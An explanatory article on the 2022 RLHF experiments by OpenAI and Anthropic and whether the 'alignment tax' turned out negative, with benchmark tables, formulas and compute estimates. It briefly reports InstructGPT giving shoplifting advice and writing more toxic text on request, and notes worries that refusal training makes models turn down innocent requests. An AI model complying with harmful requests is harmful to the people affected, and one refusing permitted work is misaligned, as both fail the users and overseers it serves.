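# The 2022 negative alignment tax findings and whether they were good or bad news for AI safety

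## Human feedback training and the idea of an alignment tax

In 2022 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Researchers concerned with AI safety had developed the method as part of their work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Many of them expected that an aligned system would take longer to build, or perform worse, than one built without that effort. They called this disadvantage the alignment tax. In the 2022 experiments the tax was negative on several measures, meaning that the models trained with RLHF were more useful than those without it.

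Safety researchers disagreed about whether the 2022 findings were good news. Some welcomed them, because companies need little persuading to adopt a safety method that improves the product. Others feared that a method that makes AI more useful also speeds up the whole field, including the parts that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Both views depend on what the training does to a model and on which quantities are compared to calculate the alignment tax.

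### Base models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. A model with no further training is called a base model. To generate text, a computer picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

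GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI built in 2020, is the base model in much of what follows. It could summarize, translate and answer questions, but it didn't always do so when asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the prompt explains that serendipity means events happening by chance in a happy way, and asks for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 produced a different definition followed by the same request, then did this twice more. Its output was quite a reasonable guess at how a vocabulary worksheet might continue, but useless as an answer.

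Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a prompt as if it were "text on a random webpage". Leike said that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go into relativity and the Big Bang. A request on a web page may be followed by an answer or just as easily by more requests, and next-word training teaches the model to favor whichever is more likely.

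Users could work around this by putting a few solved examples before the question, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and a test without such examples zero-shot. The technique takes some skill and does not change the model itself.

### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF changes a model by training it on human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues used human feedback in 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, citing long-term worries about AI systems at odds with human wishes as part of their motivation. Ouyang's team then extended it to instructions of all kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

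Human feedback training starts with demonstrations, in which contractors write the answers they would want to see. For the serendipity prompt, one wrote a sentence in which running into Margaret and meeting Tom was "a fortunate stroke of serendipity". Engineers then train the base model further on thousands of such pairs of prompt and answer. The objective is still to predict the next word, but the text now consists of answers meant to be good. This step alone, called supervised fine-tuning, makes a model that used to continue prompts like worksheets mostly answer them. However, Stiennon and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from an unlucky choice among synonyms, and that the model has to learn from the poor demonstrations as well as the good ones.

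Next come comparisons. Contractors see several answers to the same prompt (four to nine of them, in InstructGPT's case) and rank them from best to worst. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, with one preferred answer in each pair. On these pairs engineers train a second network, the preference model, which OpenAI calls a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer A to B:

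P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the preference model gives a score of 1 to a proper sentence about serendipity and −1 to GPT-3's worksheet. The gap is 2, so the model predicts an 88 percent chance that a person picks the sentence. If the scores were equal, the chance would be 50 percent. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Training adjusts the preference model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

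In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes answers to fresh prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. The quantity that the algorithm pushes up is not quite the score, however. For a prompt x and an answer y it is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

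where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used, an answer that has become a hundred times likelier than it was at the start loses about 0.09 from its score.

The penalty is there because the preference model only approximates human judgment, and is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. When Stiennon and colleagues let the optimization run too far, the predicted score kept rising while human readers came to like the summaries less. The penalty also keeps a model from settling on one style of answer for everything. Too large a penalty also does harm. Ouyang and colleagues found that people gave poor ratings both when β was zero and when it was 2, a hundred times the usual setting.

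After all three steps, InstructGPT's response to the serendipity prompt restates the definition, then gives a sentence about Lori, a newcomer to the city who is looking for work and stumbles on the perfect opportunity. The response is wordier than the contractor's version, but it does use "serendipity" in a sentence.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. It moves a model toward whatever the contractors prefer under their instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these are the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, not "human values" at large. If the contractors always choose the more helpful answer, the model becomes more helpful, including to people with bad intentions.

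### The tax as a difference

Take any measure M on which a higher score is better. The alignment tax on that measure is

tax(M) = M(unaligned model) − M(aligned model)

A positive result is a loss from using the aligned version, and a negative result is an alignment bonus. The definition needs a specified measure, because the sign can differ between measures for the same two models. Three results from Ouyang and colleagues show this for GPT-3 and the InstructGPT model of the same size. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. DROP consists of questions about a passage that require some counting or comparing, such as which age group in a town is the second largest. Its F1 score measures how far the answer's words overlap with the correct ones.

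| Measure | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 82.0 | −2.9 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1, out of 100) | 35.27 | 33.34 | 1.93 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1, out of 100) | 27.53 | 15.23 | 12.30 |

The alignment tax of RLHF has no single value, because it depends on the benchmark and the prompt. HellaSwag alone shows a bonus, while zero-shot DROP shows a heavy tax that becomes light when the prompt includes four solved examples. These results can't be added into a total, since a point on HellaSwag and a point on DROP are different things.

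In the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike later suggested measuring the tax in a common unit, the extra computing that the aligned model needs when answering to match the unaligned model's score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Leike separated this performance tax from the expense of the alignment work and from the delay before release. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost, and the process took about nine months. A model can therefore outscore its unaligned version on every test and still have required money and time to align. From here on, "alignment tax" alone means the performance tax.

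### Where the idea came from

The original concern was that alignment would take extra time. In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner, even if both had the same ideas and computers. He argued largely by analogy with space probes, which need extraordinary checking because nobody can repair them after launch, and with rockets, where most of the cost goes into preventing explosions. The proposition concerned machines far beyond GPT-3, so a chatbot's test scores in 2022 could hardly confirm or refute it.

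Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Christiano and adds that he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. In the talk, the tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* sets out Christiano's two ways of dealing with it, which are getting AI developers to pay the tax and doing research to reduce it. RLHF fits the second approach well, and Christiano co-wrote both OpenAI papers on human feedback described above.

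Few people seem to have planned for a negative alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a scale whose best case is "No Tax", where aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other end is "Max Tax", where aligning a system eliminates all of its performance. The 2022 results were better than the scale's best case because alignment improved performance.

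People worried that a high tax would leave safety methods unused. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) has the same warning about methods that make models worse at tasks people care about. Leike's essay explains how competition could cause this. If several companies sell access to models of about equal ability, and one makes its model better aligned but less skilled at some task, customers who need that skill will switch to a competitor, which is easy to do. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in such a market. Without competitors, the pressure would be weaker but still there, since a worse model is worth less to its buyers.

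Leike used image generators as an example. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with safety restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses, and Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions, attracted more users. Leike acknowledged that the products differed in other ways too, so the example illustrates the worry but doesn't prove it.

### A prompting result from December 2021

Anthropic measured an alignment tax before it had published any results with RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and tried the easiest way they could think of to get one. Two of them wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful, accurate assistant, and they placed it before each question. A base model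 continues the text it is given, and after fourteen conversations with a good assistant, the most likely continuation is another good answer.

The prompt improved the models' behavior on the researchers' own test, which had about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse response. It helped large models more than small ones. To look for an alignment tax, the researchers tested the abilities of models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without the prompt. The prompt made small models much worse at two sets of Python programming problems, but it made the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better. The researchers suspected that the long prompt confused the small models. They headed their discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

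On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small tax at every model size. This is weak evidence, since trivial changes to the test's formatting moved the scores far more than the prompt did. The programming results also came from versions of the models with extra training on Python code, so the bonus on code and the tax on Lambada were not measured on strictly the same models, unlike InstructGPT's HellaSwag and DROP figures.

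Putting text in front of a question is a very light intervention. It changes none of the model's parameters, and anyone can undo it by deleting the text. Askell and colleagues cautioned that their result "does not mean that more intensive alignment interventions will incur no cost". Eight weeks later, OpenAI announced its results from using RLHF, a more intensive intervention, to train InstructGPT.

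## A small trained model preferred to one a hundred times larger

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on human feedback produced this alignment bonus, but it also made the models worse at several standard tests of reading and translation, an alignment tax that the researchers could only partly undo.

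### How OpenAI ran the experiment

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. They used a test to screen applicants, based partly on whether applicants noticed sensitive content and ranked answers much as the researchers did. The contractors, known as labelers, wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and later judged the finished models.

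Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. They were using early versions of InstructGPT trained on demonstrations alone. Labelers had to write prompts themselves to train the first version, because GPT-3 users seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Many of these prompts stayed in the data for the first step of training.

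| Training step | Prompts | From labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Preference model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Nearly half of the requests were for open-ended writing, such as an advertisement or a short story about a bear at the beach. General questions and brainstorming made up another quarter. More than 96 percent of the text was in English.

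The researchers trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They scored the answers of all three with a single 6-billion-parameter preference model, partly because a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable in training. The smallest InstructGPT was therefore trained using a preference model more than four times its size.

For the final evaluation, the researchers used prompts from customers who had not contributed any training data. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of one baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model with only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which labelers preferred its answer, so 50 percent means they liked the two models equally.

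### What the labelers preferred

GPT-3 did worst. A few-shot prompt that showed it how to follow instructions improved its results, supervised fine-tuning improved them more, and reinforcement learning improved them most. The largest InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4 percent, plus or minus 2 points, against the supervised model.

The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, also seems to have beaten the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, and GPT-3 by a wider margin. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) concluded from the chart of win rates that adding reinforcement learning to a supervised model helped more than making the model 130 times larger.

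Ouyang and colleagues also compared the largest InstructGPT directly with GPT-3 of the same size. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time (± 3), or 71 percent (± 4) when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. They gave no direct percentage for the smallest InstructGPT against the full-size GPT-3. The smaller model ranked higher because it did better against a common opponent, and it still ranked higher when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

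The second comparison is fairer to GPT-3, since a competent user in 2022 would not have typed in a bare request, but how fair it is depends on the prompt. Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find a good one, and they kept the prompt whose answers got the highest score from the preference model. They spent far less time on this than the months that went into InstructGPT, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

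The reasons for the preference are easy to see in individual answers. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, InstructGPT began, according to Axios, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". When Ouyang and colleagues asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 wrote four options, as if for a multiple-choice exam, and chose none of them. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer that question about half the time, so in this case the training made an existing behavior reliable.

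Labelers also found invented information in 41 percent of GPT-3's answers and 21 percent of InstructGPT's on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing. InstructGPT more often kept to explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs or less.

InstructGPT still made silly mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories, including one that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it accepted false premises because few training prompts had contained them. It also hedged on simple questions, possibly because the researchers had told labelers to reward humility and the preference model had learned to reward it too.

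### The tax on standard tests

The researchers also ran the models on a range of public tests, and plain RLHF, as described in the previous section, lowered the scores on many of them. Ouyang and colleagues singled out four. HellaSwag, which measures everyday sense, and DROP, which measures reading with some arithmetic, appeared earlier. SQuADv2 also has questions about a passage, but the model must recognize when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The fourth is translation from French to English, scored by how closely the wording matches a human translation.

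To reduce these losses the researchers changed what reinforcement learning maximizes. They called the result PPO-ptx, after the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and the pretraining data that they mixed in. "InstructGPT" normally means a model trained this way. The new objective is

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z)

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's own answers y. It is the plain RLHF objective from the previous section, the preference model's score minus the β penalty.

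The second average is new. Here z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and π(z) is the probability the model now gives it. The logarithm rises when the model predicts the passage better, so this term repeats the base model's original training while the rest of the formula trains it to answer. The number γ sets the term's weight. OpenAI set γ to 27.8; setting it to zero removes the term and leaves plain RLHF.

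Suppose one passage is a French news report. A model trained for high scores on English requests could gradually get worse at predicting French. The first average would barely change, because French is rare in the customers' prompts, but the second would fall, and the algorithm would counteract the decline.

A stronger β penalty, which would have been simpler, did not do the same job when the researchers tried it on the smallest model. Even with the penalty at a hundred times its usual setting, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the score from the preference model dropped a good deal. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts don't use.

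The table gives the alignment tax in points for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without the mix. A negative number is a bonus.

| Test | Few-shot, plain RLHF | Few-shot, with mix | Zero-shot, plain RLHF | Zero-shot, with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.2 | −2.9 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| DROP | 7.5 | 1.9 | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 17.8 | −0.2 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| French to English | 13.4 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 4.6 |

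Mixing in the original text turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain and removed most of the loss in translation. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. InstructGPT trailed on SQuADv2 only without solved examples, and the two models were level with them. The mix barely helped on DROP without solved examples, where InstructGPT scored 45 percent lower than GPT-3.

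The researchers tuned γ on the smallest model by watching DROP and SQuADv2, so HellaSwag and translation are better evidence of how well the mix works on tests it wasn't tuned for. HellaSwag ended with a bonus and translation with a tax.

Some of the tax may come from how the model phrases its answers. The right answer to the DROP question about age groups is "25 to 44", and a model that puts this in a full sentence loses points for the extra words. That would explain why the DROP tax shrinks so much once the prompt includes solved examples, which show how short the answers should be. But phrasing can't explain all of the tax, because plain RLHF also lost points on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing and the test only checks which ending it assigns the highest probability.

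On other tests, InstructGPT matched or beat GPT-3. It was within about a point of GPT-3 at judging whether a film review is positive and at working out whom a pronoun refers to. On RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, it scored 15 points higher when the prompt included solved examples, although that test has only 277 questions. Its summaries also scored higher, but each of the twelve models has the same published score for news articles as for Reddit posts, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

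OpenAI announced that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests. That summary is generous, given the zero-shot DROP score. The phrase "minimal performance regressions" in the paper's abstract is only a little less generous.

The mix also reduced truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. By automatic scoring, the smallest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19 percent of the time, plain RLHF raised this to 52 percent, and adding the mix lowered it to 29. Automatic scoring exaggerated the gains, as two of the test's creators pointed out to the researchers. When people did the scoring, the improvements were small but statistically significant, except that the smallest InstructGPT, whose answers labelers preferred to those of the full-size GPT-3, did slightly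 worse than the GPT-3 of its own size. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT was truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but they changed this to "more often" in the conference version.

Later models suggest that instruction tuning can either raise or lower test scores. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025) reports that eight of nine models scored higher on its Polish exam questions after instruction tuning, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, while the ninth lost 1.8. The models' makers used various tuning methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

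### What it cost in computing

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One is the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second for a whole day, or about 86 billion billion calculations. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and training the largest InstructGPT took 60:

4.9 / 3,640 = 0.13%

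60 / 3,640 = 1.65%

Even added together, they come to less than 2 percent of GPT-3's training.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to reducing the tax. During reinforcement learning the model wrote 256,000 answers, and for each one the researchers mixed in eight passages from GPT-3's original training text. If every passage filled the model's 2,048-token limit, the passages totaled 4.2 billion tokens. That is 1.4 percent of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 originally trained on, or about 51 petaflop/s-days. By this rough estimate, plain RLHF would have taken around 9. Davidson and colleagues, who left out the mixed-in text, estimated that reinforcement learning took a similarly low amount of compute, about 0.2 percent of GPT-3's training.

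The gain looks very large next to these costs. Davidson and colleagues expressed it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. They inferred from the win rates that supervised fine-tuning was worth more than a 30-fold increase and reinforcement learning more than a further 130-fold increase, for a combined gain of more than 3,900-fold.

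They called this measure "overly optimistic" because reinforcement learning had trained the model to win exactly this kind of comparison. They found no gain on many of the standard tests, but a gain of more than 130-fold on TruthfulQA and the two summarizing tests. These three gains are weak support, because the automatic scores on TruthfulQA were exaggerated and the results for the two summarizing tests were duplicated.

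A figure in the thousands also partly reflects how little size helps a base model follow instructions. If a model ten times larger is just as likely to continue a request with more requests, any method that stops this will look equivalent to a vast amount of computing. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high number can mean extra computing achieves little on the task.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that the comparison of computing costs leaves out the cost of collecting human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues maintained that the total, including labelers and failed runs, was still "a fraction" of what GPT-3 had cost. This is compatible with Leike's later guess of 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's cost, several times the share for computing alone. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the moment, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training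 larger ones, at least for the kinds of task their customers brought. They also counted the low tax as good news for the method.

### Doubts about the preference result

Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, so the prompts were mostly direct instructions, which a base model handles badly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and they repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. One of these reads "The name of the next Star Wars movie is" and leaves the model to finish the sentence, and another is a list of film ideas with room for more. The larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before, but the results did not change significantly, so GPT-3's poor showing was not simply due to the phrasing of the requests.

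Another worry is that the labelers who judged the models had also supplied InstructGPT's training data. If they shared some peculiar taste, they would have trained it into InstructGPT and then rewarded it in the evaluation. To check this, the researchers hired new labelers from the same companies, who had contributed no training data and had taken no screening test. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In a related experiment, the researchers split the original labelers into five groups, trained preference models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the fifth group.

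Two labelers who looked at the same pair of answers agreed only about 73 percent of the time, so these percentages are not low for the task. The 85 percent preference over GPT-3 is more impressive in that light, since labelers seem to have found this choice easier than most they faced.

Both checks relied on a fairly narrow group of labelers, researchers and customers. The new labelers came from the same marketplaces as the old ones, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions that defined a good answer. Of the 19 original labelers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The labelers had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. For most of the project, the customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The evidence is strong that people like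 these labelers preferred InstructGPT for the work these customers brought to it.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from RLHF rather than from training on instructions in general. Supervised fine-tuning certainly supplied part of it. The win rates place the supervised model between GPT-3 with a good prompt and InstructGPT, so InstructGPT should have beaten the prompted GPT-3 more often than it beat the supervised model. Instead, it beat the prompted GPT-3 71 percent of the time and the supervised model 73 percent of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to divide the gain precisely between the two methods.

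A further comparison tested whether any instructions would have worked as well. The researchers trained the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn academic tests into written instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Both models also did worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts with labelers' demonstrations, so the content of the training data mattered more than the number of examples. Ouyang and colleagues thought the main problem was that academic collections favor tasks that are easy to grade, such as classifying texts and answering questions. Only about 18 percent of customers' prompts were of those kinds, while 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

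These results don't establish that InstructGPT was safer, and the instructions to labelers did little to make it so. During training, the researchers told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluation. Labelers therefore preferred InstructGPT under a somewhat stricter standard than the one used to train it. For most prompts, though, the two standards would pick the same answer, since writing an advertisement or a list of career tips seldom requires choosing between helpfulness and harmlessness.

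Where they do conflict, the effect of the training is visible. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences, many of them unpleasant, and used a program called Perspective to rate the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible.

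| Instruction | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and more toxic when asked to be offensive. In both cases, training had made the model follow the instruction more closely. With neither instruction, the two models were equally toxic. The 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT was even more toxic when asked to be offensive, with a toxicity score of 0.512 compared with 0.261 for the GPT-3 model of the same size. Training did not significantly improve results on two tests of social bias.

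The same thing happened when the models were asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that this obedience could make the models easier to misuse.

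The models that OpenAI made the default for its customers that January were updated versions of the ones in the experiment. They learned from the same human judgments by a slightly different method, which OpenAI said it would describe later. The experiment also didn't measure how much less helpful a model would become if it were trained to refuse harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work and warned that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

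## Benchmark gains in large models and the cost of harmlessness

In April 2022 Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which used RLHF to train models of seven sizes to be helpful and to avoid harmful answers. The training raised the large models' scores on most standard tests and lowered the small models' scores. But people who judged only helpfulness preferred a model trained for helpfulness alone to one also trained for harmlessness.

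### Separate judgments of help and harm

The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. The judges were crowdworkers from the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A small group produced most of the data, and at one point about 20 people accounted for some 80 percent of it. Bai and colleagues decided whom to keep by reading samples of the workers' conversations, because they thought people who wrote well would judge well. They didn't screen workers for agreement with their own judgments, and later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

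Each worker chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. In some conversations, the worker asked for help with a task, such as editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In others, called red teaming, the worker tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as toxic language or a plan for a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so the helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on and the red-teaming ones tended to get worse.

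Because the two sets of judgments were separate, the researchers could train a helpful-only model on the first set and a helpful and harmless (HH) model on both. The data came in three batches.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Models before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same models, with a preference model picking the best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
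| Models trained with RLHF, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Most of the tests used models trained on the first two batches. The third batch had the best responses, but it included no red teaming.

Anthropic's training was simpler than OpenAI's and used no human-written demonstrations. Anthropic first trained its models to answer as if the fourteen sample conversations from Askell and colleagues' prompt preceded every question, then applied reinforcement learning. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was a twentieth of OpenAI's, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They also left out the original training text that OpenAI had mixed in to limit the drop in its models' test scores.

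### Test scores at seven sizes

Bai and colleagues averaged the results of seven tests. Lambada and HellaSwag came up earlier with Askell's and OpenAI's experiments. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC cover school science, and TriviaQA has trivia questions.

RLHF lowered the small models' average scores, which the researchers described as "severe" alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no solved examples, and about the same when it did. The exception was TriviaQA, where RLHF did not help even the large models. The researchers put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, but they had no model between roughly 3 and 13 billion, so it could lie anywhere in that range.

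Anthropic's "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" says the answer to whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities "seems to be an almost-categorical no". This is true of the two largest of the seven model sizes, and it also depends on the choice of tests. InstructGPT had lost most on reading with arithmetic and on translation, and Anthropic's seven tests covered neither. On HellaSwag, the only test both companies used, plain RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model by three or four points, while Anthropic's large models gained.

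The comparison between model sizes has some weaknesses. Nearly all the human judgments concerned responses written by 52-billion-parameter models, so a preference model trained on them is less reliable on the clumsier writing of a 13-million-parameter model. Bai and colleagues noted that part of the small models' tax may therefore come from the data rather than their size. They also trained larger models for longer, because the training was more stable. The multiple-choice tests listed the possible answers in the prompt, which helps large models and hurts small ones. Bai and colleagues warned that this format makes scores appear to jump suddenly at a certain size.

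Even the small models improved by another measure. Crowdworkers preferred their responses after RLHF, although their test scores had gone down.

Large models also became more truthful on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and the gain grew with size. The researchers had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues suggested that a truly helpful model should do as well when simply asked a question as an unaligned model does when given solved examples. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a bit less than half of the gap to that standard.

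### Programming without programming lessons

Most of the crowdworkers weren't programmers, and their conversations contained hardly any code, so programming was a good test of whether RLHF damages skills that its training data barely covers.

Bai and colleagues took models with extra training on Python code, gave them the usual RLHF on ordinary conversations, and tested them on HumanEval. In this benchmark, the model is given the first lines of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the completed function to see if it works. After RLHF, small models scored worse and large models scored better. The results leave out the 3-billion-parameter model, whose training was unstable.

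RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which could hurt its results when it gets many attempts at a problem. The researchers therefore tried ten combinations of the settings that control how randomly the 52-billion-parameter models chose words, and used the best combination for each model. The RLHF model stayed ahead whether it had one attempt or a hundred.

The gains were modest, however, and a prompt did slightly better. When the researchers put sample conversations with a helpful assistant before each problem, the original code model outscored the RLHF model at many of the attempt counts tested. The sample conversations included a couple of coding examples, which the RLHF model didn't have. Even so, a developer who wanted only better code could have got it in 2022 without collecting human judgments. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, which tends to make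 models write worse code. The researchers had hoped that an aligned model would try to write correct code anyway.

In an appendix, they reported an alignment tax on predicting text, the models' original task. After RLHF, the code models assigned lower probabilities to both good and bad answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. But the models had become better at telling the two apart, favoring popular answers over unpopular ones by a wider margin.

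In another experiment, large preference models trained on both Anthropic's conversations and Stiennon and colleagues' judgments of summaries did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. This suggests that a preference model can learn to reward a specialized skill along with helpfulness and harmlessness. The result is weaker evidence about assistants, because the researchers did not train an assistant on the mixture.

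### Why size might matter

All of a model's skills depend on the same parameters, so training for one purpose can undo what the model learned for another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bai and colleagues cited earlier studies in which larger models forgot much less and learned more from the same amount of additional training. They expected this to help explain why RLHF did not reduce their large models' abilities.

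The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it. A direct test would have to track particular skills during training at each model size, using responses from models of that size. OpenAI's results also cast some doubt on the explanation, because plain RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several tests even though GPT-3 has more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent losses, but the two companies' training methods and tests differed too much to tell what does.

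Because the results differed between small and large models, Bai and colleagues suggested that safety researchers may need models close to the best available to learn the right lessons. A team that had worked only with small models would have concluded that alignment makes models less capable.

### What the bonus leaves out

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay that treats RLHF as an early example of one, quotes the statement in the paper's discussion that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models". The paper contains no result showing that making a large model harmless cost nothing in helpfulness, though the passage is easy to read that way.

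The enhancement is a difference between models trained with RLHF and models without it. In the case of an HH model, this combines the effects of two kinds of training. Suppose that training for helpfulness adds ten points on some measure and training for harmlessness takes away three. The HH model is then seven points better than the base model, and the comparison shows a bonus even though harmlessness had a price. To find that price, the helpful-only model has to take the base model's place in the formula for the tax:

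cost of harmlessness = helpfulness(helpful-only model) − helpfulness(HH model)

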